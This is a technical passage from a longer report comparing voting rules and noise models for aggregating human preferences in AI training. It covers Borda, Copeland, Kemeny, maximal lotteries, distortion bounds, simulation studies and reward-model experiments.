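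A designer could easily miss the difference between these two models, because the best of three options comes first, second and last with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in both, if φ is 0.5 in the Mallows model. The models differ only in how they treat the order of the losing options. Suppose 55 raters rank the options A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. If A is correct, the 45 have each wrongly put two options above it, which makes 90 errors. If B is correct, the 55 have each wrongly put A above it, which makes 55 errors. Conitzer and Sandholm's model counts only these errors, so it favours B. The Mallows model also counts errors in the order of the losers. If A is best, this need not add any errors, because all 100 raters put B above C. If B is best, it adds at least 45, because the raters split 55 to 45 on the order of A and C. B's total is then at least 100 errors against A's 90, so the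 Mallows model favours A.

The choice of noise model can therefore determine which rule is best. This is also true when raters approve any number of options instead of ranking them. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) adapts the Mallows model to such ballots, using two standard measures of how far a ballot is from the truth. With the Hamming distance, which counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted options, the best rule is ordinary approval voting. With the Jaccard distance, which divides that count by the number of options in either the ballot or the truth, the best rule gives each approval on a ballot with j options a weight of 1/j. Suppose two raters approve only A, two approve B and C, and one approves B and D. B wins under ordinary approval voting by 3 to 2, but A wins under the weighted rule by 2 to 1.5.

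It also matters whether the aim is to recover the whole ranking or only the best option. Kemeny returns the most probable ranking, but the option at the top of it isn't always the one most likely to be best. In the 55/45 profile, B is more likely than A to be best under the Mallows model only if φ is above about 0.954, which means raters are barely better than chance. A, B, C is still the most probable single ranking in that case, but the two rankings with B on top are together more probable than the two with A on top.

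### Best under one model or reliable under many

Some sensible rules, such as Copeland, are not the best estimator of the correct option under any model with independent, equally accurate raters. When raters are independent, the likelihoods from two groups multiply, so adding a group whose reports make all the options equally likely shouldn't change another group's result. Under Copeland, it can. Suppose two raters give each of the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Majorities of these six prefer A to C, C to B, and B to A, so all three options tie. Three other raters, two with A, B, C and one with B, A, C, elect A. When the groups merge, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so Copeland returns B.

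This is not a strong reason to reject Copeland, since nobody knows the exact noise model of real raters. Ioannis Caragiannis, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah proposed instead that a rule should find the truth with a probability approaching 1 as the number of raters grows, under a wide family of noise models. A rule can meet this standard without being the best under any of those models.

For the six rules in this comparison, the conditions are fairly simple:

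- Plurality succeeds in the limit if the planted option gets more first places than any other on average.
- Borda succeeds if the planted option has the best average position. So does the Bradley-Terry fit, if the data cover all pairs evenly.
- Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries succeed if more than half of raters can be expected to put the planted option above each rival.

All these conditions hold under the Mallows model with φ below 1, and under Plackett-Luce with a single strongest option. Given enough raters, all six rules will recover the planted option almost every time, so a test can show only which rules need fewer raters.

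Under other noise models, the rules keep giving different results however many raters there are. Suppose A is the correct option, each rater has a 55% chance of reporting the correct order A, B, C, and the rest share a misconception and report B, C, A. With 101 raters, Copeland recovers A about 84% of the time and Borda about 1% of the time. As raters are added, these rates approach 100% and 0%. If the designer instead plants B as the correct option and treats the 55% as mistaken, Copeland recovers B about 16% of the time and Borda about 99% of the time. Neither result shows that one rule is better in general, because which rule succeeds depends on which group the designer assumes is mistaken.

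### Why a Bradley-Terry fit follows Borda

The Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order as Borda when the data contain equally many comparisons for every pair and each option has its own free score. The proof is short and starts from the probability σ(r(a) − r(z)) that the model assigns to a beating z, where r is an option's score.

1. Consider one pair, a and z. If raters prefer a more often than the model predicts, raising a's score improves the fit on that pair. If they prefer it less often, lowering the score does. The size of the improvement for a small change is proportional to the gap between the actual share and the predicted share.
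2. At the best fit, these gaps must cancel out over all of a's opponents, since otherwise a change in a's score would still improve the fit. The sum of a's predicted shares therefore equals the sum of its actual shares.
3. Add one half to both sums, as if a also faced itself and tied. The predicted sum is now f(r(a)), where f(t) adds up σ(t − r(z)) over all the options z. This function is the same for every option. The actual sum is a's average Borda points per rater plus one half.
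4. f always increases with t. An option with more Borda points must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in the second step back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to describe the raters correctly, and in the 55/45 profile the model clearly doesn't. A wins 55% of its comparisons against each opponent, so its Borda score is 0.55. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, which average to a score of 0.725, and C's score is 0.225. The fitted score for B is about 0.53 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but 55% actually prefer A.

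If developers first replace each split with the majority's label, A wins every comparison with B and C, and B wins every comparison with C. The actual sums in step 2 then count majority victories: two for A, one for B and none for C. By the same argument, the scores now rank the options by number of victories, which is the Copeland rule. Because A never loses, its best-fitting score is infinite. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite and doesn't change the ranking, because it only adds another increasing term to f.

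### Near-duplicate options

If the designer deletes C from the 55/45 profile, A beats B by 55 to 45 under both Borda and majority rule. No rater has changed their mind about A and B, but B no longer gets points for ranking above C. C comes directly after B in all 100 rankings, as a slightly worse paraphrase of the same answer might. Adding a weak copy of B to the options can therefore make B win under Borda.

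Copies can also have the opposite effect. If raters can't tell nine versions of B apart, comparisons between those versions split evenly, which pulls each version's average down to 0.545. A stays at 0.55 and wins. Under plurality, an option and its copies split first-place votes, so if a copy of A takes 25 of A's 55, B wins with 45.

With model outputs, the number of near-copies may reflect how developers sampled the answers more than what raters want. Halpern and colleagues report a requirement that when developers add an answer almost identical to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score and the existing answers' scores should barely change. A standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this requirement, but Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang found a weighted version that meets it. It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other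 candidate, so answers with close neighbors count for less.

The remedy requires someone to choose a way of measuring the distance between answers, and it requires preferences to change only gradually as answers change. A population that unanimously prefers B to an almost identical C violates the second requirement.

Adding exact copies of an option to a maximal lottery only affects how the copies share that option's probability, but adding a near-copy can change the result. If A is the majority winner and 51 of 100 raters slightly prefer an added paraphrase of it, the paraphrase can take all of A's probability. This hardly matters to users, but if A was the planted option, the test would record a complete failure. A designer who includes near-duplicates should therefore count any version of the planted answer as a success.

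### Different utilities behind the same rankings

So far, the planted option has been a true answer. To plant a welfare optimum, the designer also has to choose utilities, as with the 21 raters earlier. Both rows of this table fit the 55/45 profile:

| Utilities of the 55 raters | Utilities of the 45 raters | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | B 1, C 0.5, A 0 | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
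| A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | B 1, C 0.9, A 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.505 | 0.405 |

In the first row, the 55 raters like B nearly as much as A, while the other 45 strongly dislike A, so B is the welfare optimum. In the second row, the 45 find every option acceptable and the 55 strongly prefer A, so A is the optimum. Rankings alone cannot determine which option the designer should plant. If a test uses the two rows equally often, no rule that receives only the rankings can recover the optimum more than half the time. Rankings do rule out C, because every rater prefers B to C.

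### Distortion

Since no rule can always find the welfare optimum from rankings, theorists also study how much welfare a rule can lose. A rule's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case the assumptions allow. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest possible welfare, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of that.

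The worst case depends heavily on which utilities are allowed. With no restrictions, choosing A in the 55/45 profile could be arbitrarily bad, because the 55 raters might barely care about any of the options while the 45 care enormously about B. A common restriction sets each rater's utility at 0 for the least-liked option and 1 for the favourite. A then averages 0.55, and B averages between 0.45 and 1. B's average could be up to 1.82 times A's (1/0.55), while A's could be at most 1.22 times B's (0.55/0.45), so B is the safer choice by this standard. However, the restriction excludes the second row of the table, where 45 raters value their last choice at 0.8 and A is clearly better.

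Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, review results for another common restriction, that each rater's utilities add up to 1. With m options, the best possible distortion grows as m² for deterministic rules and as the square root of m for randomized rules. Neither guarantee is much use for a language model, because the number of possible answers is practically unlimited.

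Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain bounds that don't depend on the number of options, by making a stronger assumption about how raters choose. Their assumptions are:

- Each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and may otherwise differ in any way.
- A rater who compares x with y picks x with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that rater's own utility. The parameter η (which the paper calls β) is the same for everyone.
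- The two options in a comparison are independent draws from a fixed distribution that includes every option.
- The number of raters is unlimited, and the analysis covers one prompt at a time, so the reward model makes no errors in generalising to new prompts.

At η = 1, a rater picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 73% of the time, and at η = 5, about 99% of the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least

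(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable because less random choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. A rater who slightly prefers x often picks y, and one who strongly prefers x rarely does, but as η increases, both pick x nearly every time.

A small example with η = 5 and 100 options shows where this bound comes from. About 2.5% of raters value option x at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining 97.5% value x at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group almost always picks x and the second picks it slightly less than half the time, so x wins exactly 50% of its comparisons with each other option. The other options also tie with each other. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish x from the rest, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other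 option. Every rule that treats the options alike recovers the welfare optimum 1% of the time, the same as guessing, but the welfare loss is limited to a factor of about 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds for particular methods. They consider both free choice among the options and the more realistic case in which training can move the model only a limited distance from its original behaviour. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is the version of maximal lotteries used to train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

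| Method | Free choice | Limited distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per rater | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| Maximal lotteries, NLHF | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Borda, RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most of order η² | At least exponential in η |

The approximations hold for large η. If the two options in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF in the right-hand column has no upper limit, even at a fixed η.

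These results favour maximal lotteries, but they concern the worst-case population for each method. They don't show how the methods compare on a typical population, and the order can reverse. In the 55/45 profile, for example, maximal lotteries choose A, which is the worse choice in the first row of the table. The guarantee also assumes that raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise. If they always choose the option they prefer, their choices carry no information about how strongly they prefer it.

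Ge and colleagues, by contrast, assume that raters report their rankings without error, and restrict the utilities. Each option has d numerical features, each rater puts a weight on every feature, and the rater's utility is the weighted sum. If all features and weights are non-negative and scaled to add up to 1, and the options are varied enough to represent every rater's priorities, the best randomised rule has a distortion of the order of the square root of d, however many options there are. Duplicates don't weaken this bound, because a copy has the same features as the original and adds no new possibilities for the raters' utilities. However, the designer has to know which features matter to people.

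Developers can also reduce the loss by asking each rater for more than one comparison. If half the raters strongly prefer x and half strongly prefer y, single comparisons split evenly, just as they do when every rater is indifferent. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured. Two answers from the same person show which preferences occur together, information that is lost when developers pool single comparisons from anonymous raters.

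## Simulations that compare voting rules

The theoretical results mostly describe groups of unlimited size. Simulations, and exact calculations where profiles are small enough, show how often each rule succeeds with eleven, fifty or a thousand raters.

### One correct option among three

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how often five rules select a correct option from three. They gave each option a probability of being a rater's first choice, with the correct option highest, and filled the later places by the Plackett-Luce procedure. Besides plurality and Borda, they tested three rules:

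- The pairwise rule returns the majority winner, and fails if there isn't one.
- Hare, also known as instant-runoff voting, removes the option with the fewest first places and repeats until one remains.
- Coombs does the same, but removes the option with the most last places.

These are their recovery rates when raters rank the correct option first with probability 0.40 and each wrong option first with probability 0.30. The last row is derived from their figures.

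| Raters | Plurality | Pairwise | Borda | Hare | Coombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.419 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| 31 | 0.581 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.675 |
| 51 | 0.666 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| 71 | 0.726 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| 11, counting only profiles with a single winner | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Borda ranks fourth with 11 raters and first with 51, but much of this change comes from List and Goodin counting every tie as a failure. With 11 raters, plurality ties in about 22% of profiles and Borda in about 10%. Hare and Coombs almost never tie, because they remove all the options tied for elimination at once. In profiles where a rule returned a single winner, the five rules perform nearly equally with 11 raters, with Borda slightly ahead.

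The effect is even clearer when the options are almost equally popular. With first-place probabilities of 0.335 for the correct option and 0.3325 for each of the others, the rates for 51 raters range from 0.311 for plurality to 0.339 for Coombs. Plurality seems to do worse than guessing, but among profiles with a single winner, all five rules are right between 34% and 35% of the time. List and Goodin suggest that Hare and Coombs are slightly better than the other rules at finding the correct option, but in this case their whole advantage comes from breaking ties.

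Plurality is at a disadvantage in larger groups. In the 0.40 case with 51 raters, it is right in 71% of the profiles where it returns a single winner, compared with 79% for Borda. Its recovery rate with 71 raters is still below Borda's with 51, so switching from plurality to Borda improves recovery more than adding twenty raters does. When the correct option has a clearer lead, with probabilities of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24, all five rules succeed at least 97% of the time with 51 raters. List and Goodin conclude that groups of moderate size can choose among the rules on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity, with little loss of accuracy.

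That conclusion depends on the noise model. The rankings are Plackett-Luce, so the Borda column also shows how a Bradley-Terry fit to complete rankings would perform when its assumption holds. The profiles contain few circular majorities. Only 7% lack a majority winner with 11 raters, and 3% with 71. The test therefore provides little information about how Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries differ.

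### Majority winners and welfare

In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) measured how often seven rules choose the majority winner and how much welfare they secure. He used two kinds of profile. In a "random society", raters' preferences are unrelated to each other, as in impartial culture. In his spatial (Euclidean) model, raters and options have normally distributed positions, and a rater's utility for an option falls with the distance between them.

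The seven rules include approval voting and two that are new to this report, runoff and Black. Runoff holds a head-to-head contest between the two options with the most first-place votes. Black returns the majority winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

Merrill's welfare score compares the average utility of a rule's winners with two benchmarks:

score = (winner − random option) / (best option − random option)

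A score of 100% means the rule always picks the welfare optimum, and 0% means it does no better than a random choice. Like regret, the score depends on how good the chosen option is, so it is not a recovery rate.

Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints results from Merrill's 1988 book for five options and 1,000 raters, though one of its footnotes mentions 200 raters. The table shows the random society and two of the eight spatial settings, both two-dimensional. The options are scattered as widely as the raters in the "spread" setting and half as widely in the "central" setting. Each cell gives the share of majority winners found, then the welfare score, both in percent.

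| Rule | Random society | Spread options | Central options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 / 70 | 57 / 64 | 21 / −1 |
| Runoff | 82 / 81 | 80 / 86 | 31 / 28 |
| Hare | 88 / 82 | 78 / 88 | 34 / 40 |
| Approval | 67 / 90 | 74 / 96 | 73 / 96 |
| Borda | 85 / 95 | 86 / 98 | 84 / 97 |
| Coombs | 90 / 87 | 97 / 96 | 90 / 92 |
| Black | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 96 |

The first figure covers only profiles with a majority winner, which make up 76% of profiles in the random society and at least 98% in the spatial settings. Black's method scores 100% by definition.

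The rules rank differently depending on the target, even on identical profiles. Coombs finds the majority winner more often than Borda in all three settings, but Borda produces more welfare. In the random society, Hare beats approval by 21 points on majority winners but loses to it by 8 on welfare.

Merrill also checked how often the majority winner is the welfare optimum. Among profiles that have a majority winner, the two coincide in 78% of cases in the random society and in 80% to 90% in the spatial settings. A rule that always returns the majority winner would therefore miss the welfare optimum in 10% to 22% of these profiles. Yet Black's welfare score never falls below 93%, so most of the misses must reduce welfare only slightly. A developer who cares about average satisfaction would learn more from the welfare score here than from a recovery rate.

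A designer can even choose a target that guarantees a particular rule's success. Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, scored 16 rules by how often they pick the majority winner and the Borda winner. The Borda rule picked the majority winner about 85% of the time, and it always picks the Borda winner by definition.

### Why central options defeat some rules

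Plurality and Hare do badly in the central setting because the best option can have few first places. Suppose raters' positions on a line follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the options are at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The middle option beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but only the 20% of raters between −0.25 and 0.25 rank it first, so it comes last under plurality and Hare eliminates it first. Coombs keeps it because nobody ranks it last. If the outer options move to −2 and 2, the middle option gets 68% of first places and wins under all these rules.

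Adding raters doesn't solve this problem. Chamberlin and Cohen's 1978 simulations, also reprinted by Accurate Democracy, used four options and four dimensions. In their most central setting, where the options were 0.4 times as spread out as the raters, Hare picked the majority winner in 72% of profiles with 21 raters but only 32% with 1,000. Plurality fell from 59% to 27%. The central option sometimes gets enough first places by luck in a small group, but this is less likely in a large group. Borda stayed about level, at 83% and 85%.

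In the same simulations, Hare did slightly better than Borda under impartial culture with 1,000 raters (92% to 89%). An experimenter who tested only impartial culture would prefer Hare, even though testing only central options would lead them to reject it.

Merrill's 1985 follow-up, *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, suggests that many rules would find the majority winner more often if raters were less certain where the options stood. This is probably because uncertainty spreads first-place rankings more evenly, so the central option gets more of them.

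The setting closest to AI training depends on how much the candidate answers vary compared with the raters' tastes. Answers sampled from one language model may well vary less than the tastes of the people judging them, though these simulations can't settle that. If so, the central setting is more relevant than the spread one.

### Choosing a site from imperfect cues

Plurality looks much better in Hastie and Kameda's *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* (2005). Their simulated groups look for the best of several sites, and each member judges the sites from cues that are only partly reliable, so the best site is a true answer rather than the centre of a range of tastes. Hastie and Kameda compared nine group decision rules by how good the chosen sites were. Majority and plurality voting performed about as well as much more demanding rules, including one that averages the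 members' judgments, and plurality matched the rule that returns the majority winner.

The result is less surprising given that a vote preserves much of the information in members' judgments when their errors are independent. In an example with two sites, members' errors follow the same normal distribution, and each member alone picks the better site 60% of the time. With 11 members, averaging their estimates finds the better site 80% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. With 51 members, the rates are 96% and 93%. Unlike voting, averaging also requires everyone to use the same numerical scale.

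This comparison assumes that errors are independent and centred on the truth. The best site then tends to get the most first-place votes, so plurality tends to choose it. In Merrill's central setting, the best option tends to get few first-place votes, and plurality does no better than a random choice.

The next table puts the results side by side, for the three rules that appear in most of these studies.

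| Study | Planted option | Why raters differ | Options, raters | Plurality | Borda | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Goodin | True answer | Error (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 3, 51 | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| Merrill, 1988 figures | Majority winner | Random preferences | 5, 1,000 | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Merrill, 1988 figures | Majority winner | Position, central options | 5, 1,000 | 21% | 84% | 100% |
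| Chamberlin and Cohen | Option nearest the centre | Position, central options | 4, 1,000 | 23% | 81% | 87% |
| Hastie and Kameda | Best site | Imperfect cues | Several, small groups | Level with pairwise | Not compared here | Level with plurality |

The fourth row scores the rules against the theoretical centre of the population, a point outside the profile. Plurality scored 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and picked the option furthest from the centre 38% of the time. Borda is never far behind in the rows that include it, so it is a reasonably safe choice across these designs, but none of them includes the near-duplicate options or shared misconceptions that can make Borda fail.

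The number of options also matters, although few of these figures isolate its effect. With two options, all the rules reduce to a majority vote. Merrill's random society, with five options, can be roughly compared with Chamberlin and Cohen's impartial culture, with four, since both have 1,000 raters. From four options to five, the rate of finding the majority winner falls from 69% to 60% for plurality, 89% to 85% for Borda, 92% to 88% for Hare and 91% to 90% for Coombs. Hare leads Coombs with four options and trails it with five, but the gaps are only one or two points and could be due to chance. Plurality's larger drop is more credible, because adding options splits the first-place votes further.

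### Choosing a rule by its consistency

All these tests require someone to decide what is correct. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a method that doesn't. It chooses whichever rule gives the most similar results when different raters from the same group do the judging:

1. Divide the raters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, which gives two rankings per rule.
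3. Count the pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

A rule that always returned the same ranking regardless of the raters would have no disagreement. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only rules that treat all options alike. The half-point for ties stops a rule from doing well by tying all the options.

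They avoid assuming a ground truth because they think the assumption may be fundamentally flawed where people have legitimate differences of opinion, as in AI alignment. They also object that choosing only among maximum likelihood estimators would exclude many sensible rules. Consistency has its own value in this setting because a developer hears from a limited set of raters and would not want the final model to depend on who happened to be included.

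### Does consistency indicate correctness?

Berker and colleagues tested their method on profiles with a planted ranking. They generated 50 profiles from a Mallows model with φ = 0.4 and 50 from a Plackett-Luce model. Each profile had 100 raters and 100 options, but each rater ranked only ten options, and each option appeared in ten rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, each option was e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as strong as the next.

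The candidates included Kemeny, a Plackett-Luce fit, Borda, plurality and several other rules that award points by position. One of these was a scoring rule that a search program had tuned for low disagreement between the halves. For each rule and profile, the experimenters measured two distances:

- The distance between the rankings from the two halves, averaged over ten random divisions. They gave less weight to options whose rankings fell mostly in one half, since the other half had little information about them.
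- The distance between the planted ranking and the rule's ranking for all 100 raters.

Rules whose rankings from the two halves disagreed more were also further from the planted ranking. Kemeny did best on both measures in the Mallows profiles, and the Plackett-Luce fit did best on both in the Plackett-Luce profiles. These are the maximum likelihood estimators for the two models, so comparing the halves identified the statistically appropriate rule without information about which model had produced the data. The experiment measured distances between whole rankings, so it doesn't show how often the rules recovered the best option.

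The Mallows setting contains very little noise. With 100 options, a φ of 0.4 is a norm-φ of about 0.03, where 1 is pure noise. A complete ranking would have about 65 of its 4,950 pairs in the wrong order. If each rater's ten options were drawn at random from such a ranking, the rater would misorder only 0.6 of 45 pairs on average. Even if the noise applied separately to each set of ten, norm-φ would be 0.23, far below the 0.7 to 0.8 that Szufa and colleagues recommend for imitating typical real profiles.

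The main difficulty was missing data. One hundred raters who each order 45 pairs provide 4,500 comparisons, fewer than one for each pair of options, and each half of the data contains about 2,250. The experiment therefore shows that consistency is a good guide to accuracy when raters are reliable and each sees a small share of the pairs. It doesn't show how good a guide consistency is when raters disagree as much as people usually do.

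More noise would not necessarily break the relationship, but a shared bias would. The reason is easiest to see with a numerical estimate, whose expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

The variance comes from the choice of raters. If two independent groups of raters each produce an estimate, the expected squared difference between the estimates is twice the variance, because the bias is the same for both groups and cancels out.

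Berker and colleagues use this relationship to motivate their method. Among unbiased estimators, the most consistent is also the most accurate. Instead of unbiasedness, they require a rule to treat all options and all raters alike, but this can't remove a bias that the raters share. Their Mallows and Plackett-Luce profiles contain no such bias, because errors in both models are centred on the planted ranking.

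Suppose raters choose between two answers, and each independently picks the correct one 60% of the time. Two groups of 101 raters then reach the same majority decision in about 96% of cases. If a shared liking for long answers instead makes each rater pick the wrong answer 60% of the time, the two groups still agree in about 96% of cases but are nearly always wrong, so their rate of agreement can't distinguish the two situations.

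A shared bias can also lead the method to the worse of two rules. Take the earlier example in which A is correct, each rater has a 55% chance of reporting A, B, C, and the rest share a misconception and report B, C, A. Split 202 raters into two halves of 101 and compare Borda with Copeland:

| Rule | The halves choose the same winner | One half recovers A |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 98% | 1% |
| Copeland | 74% | 84% |

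Borda is the more consistent rule because it returns B almost every time. The split-half method would therefore choose Borda, although Copeland is right far more often. Comparing whole rankings instead of winners leads to the same choice. Both rules treat all options equally and all raters equally, so the restriction on candidate rules excludes neither.

Group decisions offer no general protection against shared bias. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed studies that compared individuals with groups and found no clear or general pattern of either being more biased.

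The same uncertainty affects the method's results on real data. Berker and colleagues applied it to peer reviews of proposals for ALMA, a large radio telescope, where each of more than 1,600 reviewers ranked ten proposals. Borda, the Plackett-Luce fit and the tuned scoring rule had similarly low disagreement. Kemeny, the best rule in the Mallows simulation, did notably worse, although the experimenters had to stop its search for the best ranking after 15 minutes per division. The observatory can reasonably conclude that Borda would make its decisions depend less on who reviews which proposal. But if reviewers share a preference for fashionable topics, Borda may just reproduce that preference more reliably.

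## Simulations of reward learning

The simulations so far applied each rule directly to the raters' judgments. In AI training, developers train a reward model on those judgments and then usually use it to train a language model. Researchers test this whole process by planting preferences in artificial training data, running the training, and checking which option ranks highest.

### Hidden context

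*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. It tests the effect of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or goal. Each option in the artificial data is a number *a* between 0 and 1. If *a* is below 0.8, the option's utility is *a*. Otherwise, its utility is either 2*a* or 0, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable.

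Average utility equals *a* in both ranges, so the welfare optimum is the option at *a* = 1. However, that option is worthless half the time and wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while an option just below 0.8 wins about 90%. In the experiment, the Bradley-Terry scores closely followed these win rates (the Borda count) rather than average utility. A tester who planted the welfare optimum as the correct option would have recorded a failure no matter how many comparisons the model received.

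The design guarantees this gap because it puts the highest average utilities where utilities vary most. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the design to illustrate their proof that the standard fit follows Borda, and to test reward models that output a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. These models gave the options above 0.8 a wide distribution. A developer can use this width to see where hidden context matters, but someone still has to decide how to choose between a safe option and a divisive one.

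### Three ways to lose the planted option

The reward model in that experiment correctly learned its aggregation rule, but the rule selects a different option from the one that maximises welfare. Training can also produce a reward model that misses the planted option even when the rule would select it.

One reason the planted option can lose is that there are too few comparisons. Suppose 55% of raters prefer it to its rival. A sample of 25 comparisons will favour the rival about 31% of the time, while a sample of 1,001 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. Even a large dataset can have few comparisons per pair, since ten options form 45 pairs and 1,000 comparisons provide only about 22 for each.

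Another cause is a reward model that cannot rank the correct answer first. If a model scores answers by multiplying their length by a single learned weight, it can put the shortest or the longest answer first, but never one of medium length, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on.

Finally, reinforcement learning can amplify a small error in the scores. Suppose the reward model gives the planted answer a score of 1.00 and a worse answer 1.05. In the idealised case described earlier, where training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), this error multiplies the odds in favour of the worse answer by 1.6 at β = 10 and by about 148 at β = 100.

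A tester can locate the failure by checking which option leads at four points:

1. when the rule receives the exact share of raters who prefer each option to each other option;
2. when the rule receives only the sampled comparisons;
3. in the reward model's scores;
4. in the trained model's answers.

For example, if the planted option leads at the second point but not at the third, the fault is in fitting the reward model. If it doesn't lead at the first point, the rule itself favours another option. Each study below covers only part of this chain.

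### A majority winner in a trained language model

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trained language models to name a favourite colour. In their first artificial population, two in five raters rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority winner, because it beats both other colours by 3 to 2. Red is the Borda winner, with 7 points to blue's 6.

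The experimenters generated 2,048 comparisons. For each one, they drew two colours at random, then drew a rater, and recorded which colour that rater preferred. They then took three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and used one as the reward model. They trained the second on the reward model's scores with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the third with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which approximates a maximal lottery.

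In SPO, the model produces several answers, and each answer's reward is the share of raters who prefer it to the others, averaged over those others. The model then shifts towards the answers with higher rewards and repeats the process. Because the competing answers come from the model itself, the rewards change as it learns. In the first population, they work out as follows:

| Competing answers | Reward for red | Reward for blue | Reward for green |
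|---|---|---|---|
| An equal mix of all three | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| All red | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All blue | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Red has the highest reward at first, but blue overtakes it once the model mostly answers red. When the model mostly answers blue, no other colour has a higher reward, so the model keeps mostly answering blue. By contrast, a reward model's scores stay fixed during PPO, so red keeps the highest reward.

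The results matched this reasoning. The PPO model gave red and the SPO model gave blue, each with a probability close to 1. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green from the options, both models gave blue. Including green, which no rater ranks first, had therefore changed the PPO model's answer from blue to red.

Sample size can't explain the difference. With about 683 comparisons for each pair of colours, red's lead under Borda and blue's lead under majority rule are each about five standard errors. The reward model also had only three short answers to score. The experiment therefore isolates the aggregation rule, and each method returned the option its rule selects.

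The target favours the proposed method by construction, since a maximal lottery always gives a majority winner all the probability. If the target had been the Borda winner, PPO would have succeeded and SPO would have failed. The authors justify their choice by arguing that a model should return what most people prefer. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies adapted versions of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. No ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of the original conditions. The experiment adds no evidence for or against this argument for majority rule.

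A third population is split equally among three rankings of the colours: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. Majorities therefore prefer red to green, green to blue, and blue to red, and all three colours have the same Borda score. The SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the PPO model always gave green in the run that the paper describes. Sampling error alone would typically put one colour a few hundredths of a point ahead in the reward model. The experimenters had set the usual penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, so even a lead this small could result in PPO always giving the same colour.

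The even split is weaker evidence for SPO than it looks, because two measures meant to keep the SPO model exploring also pushed it towards an even split, which was the correct result. The experimenters replaced 10% of each batch with an even mix of the three colours and increased a bonus for varied answers. A circle with unequal majorities would be a harder test. If 55% of raters prefer red to blue, 60% prefer blue to green and 65% prefer green to red, the maximal lottery gives red a probability of 1/3, blue 1/2 and green 1/6.

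The two methods also received different training. SPO looked up the raters' vote shares directly in the data, while PPO relied on a reward model that had to learn them. SPO ran for 30 passes and PPO for four. These differences probably don't affect the choice between red and blue, which follows from the rules, but the experiment doesn't test whether SPO would still work if it also had to learn the vote shares.

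With open-ended text, a single majority winner will rarely exist, because a slight variation on any answer may be just as popular. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest using the Smith set instead, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside it by majority. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries. A tester could count any answer in the set as a success, although the set can include every option if majority preferences form a large enough cycle.

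### Changing only the loss function

The colour experiments changed the whole training method at once. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) changed only the loss function, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. Its reward model is a list of scores, one for each of five, seven or nine options, so it can represent any ranking. No language model was trained, so policy optimisation could not introduce errors.

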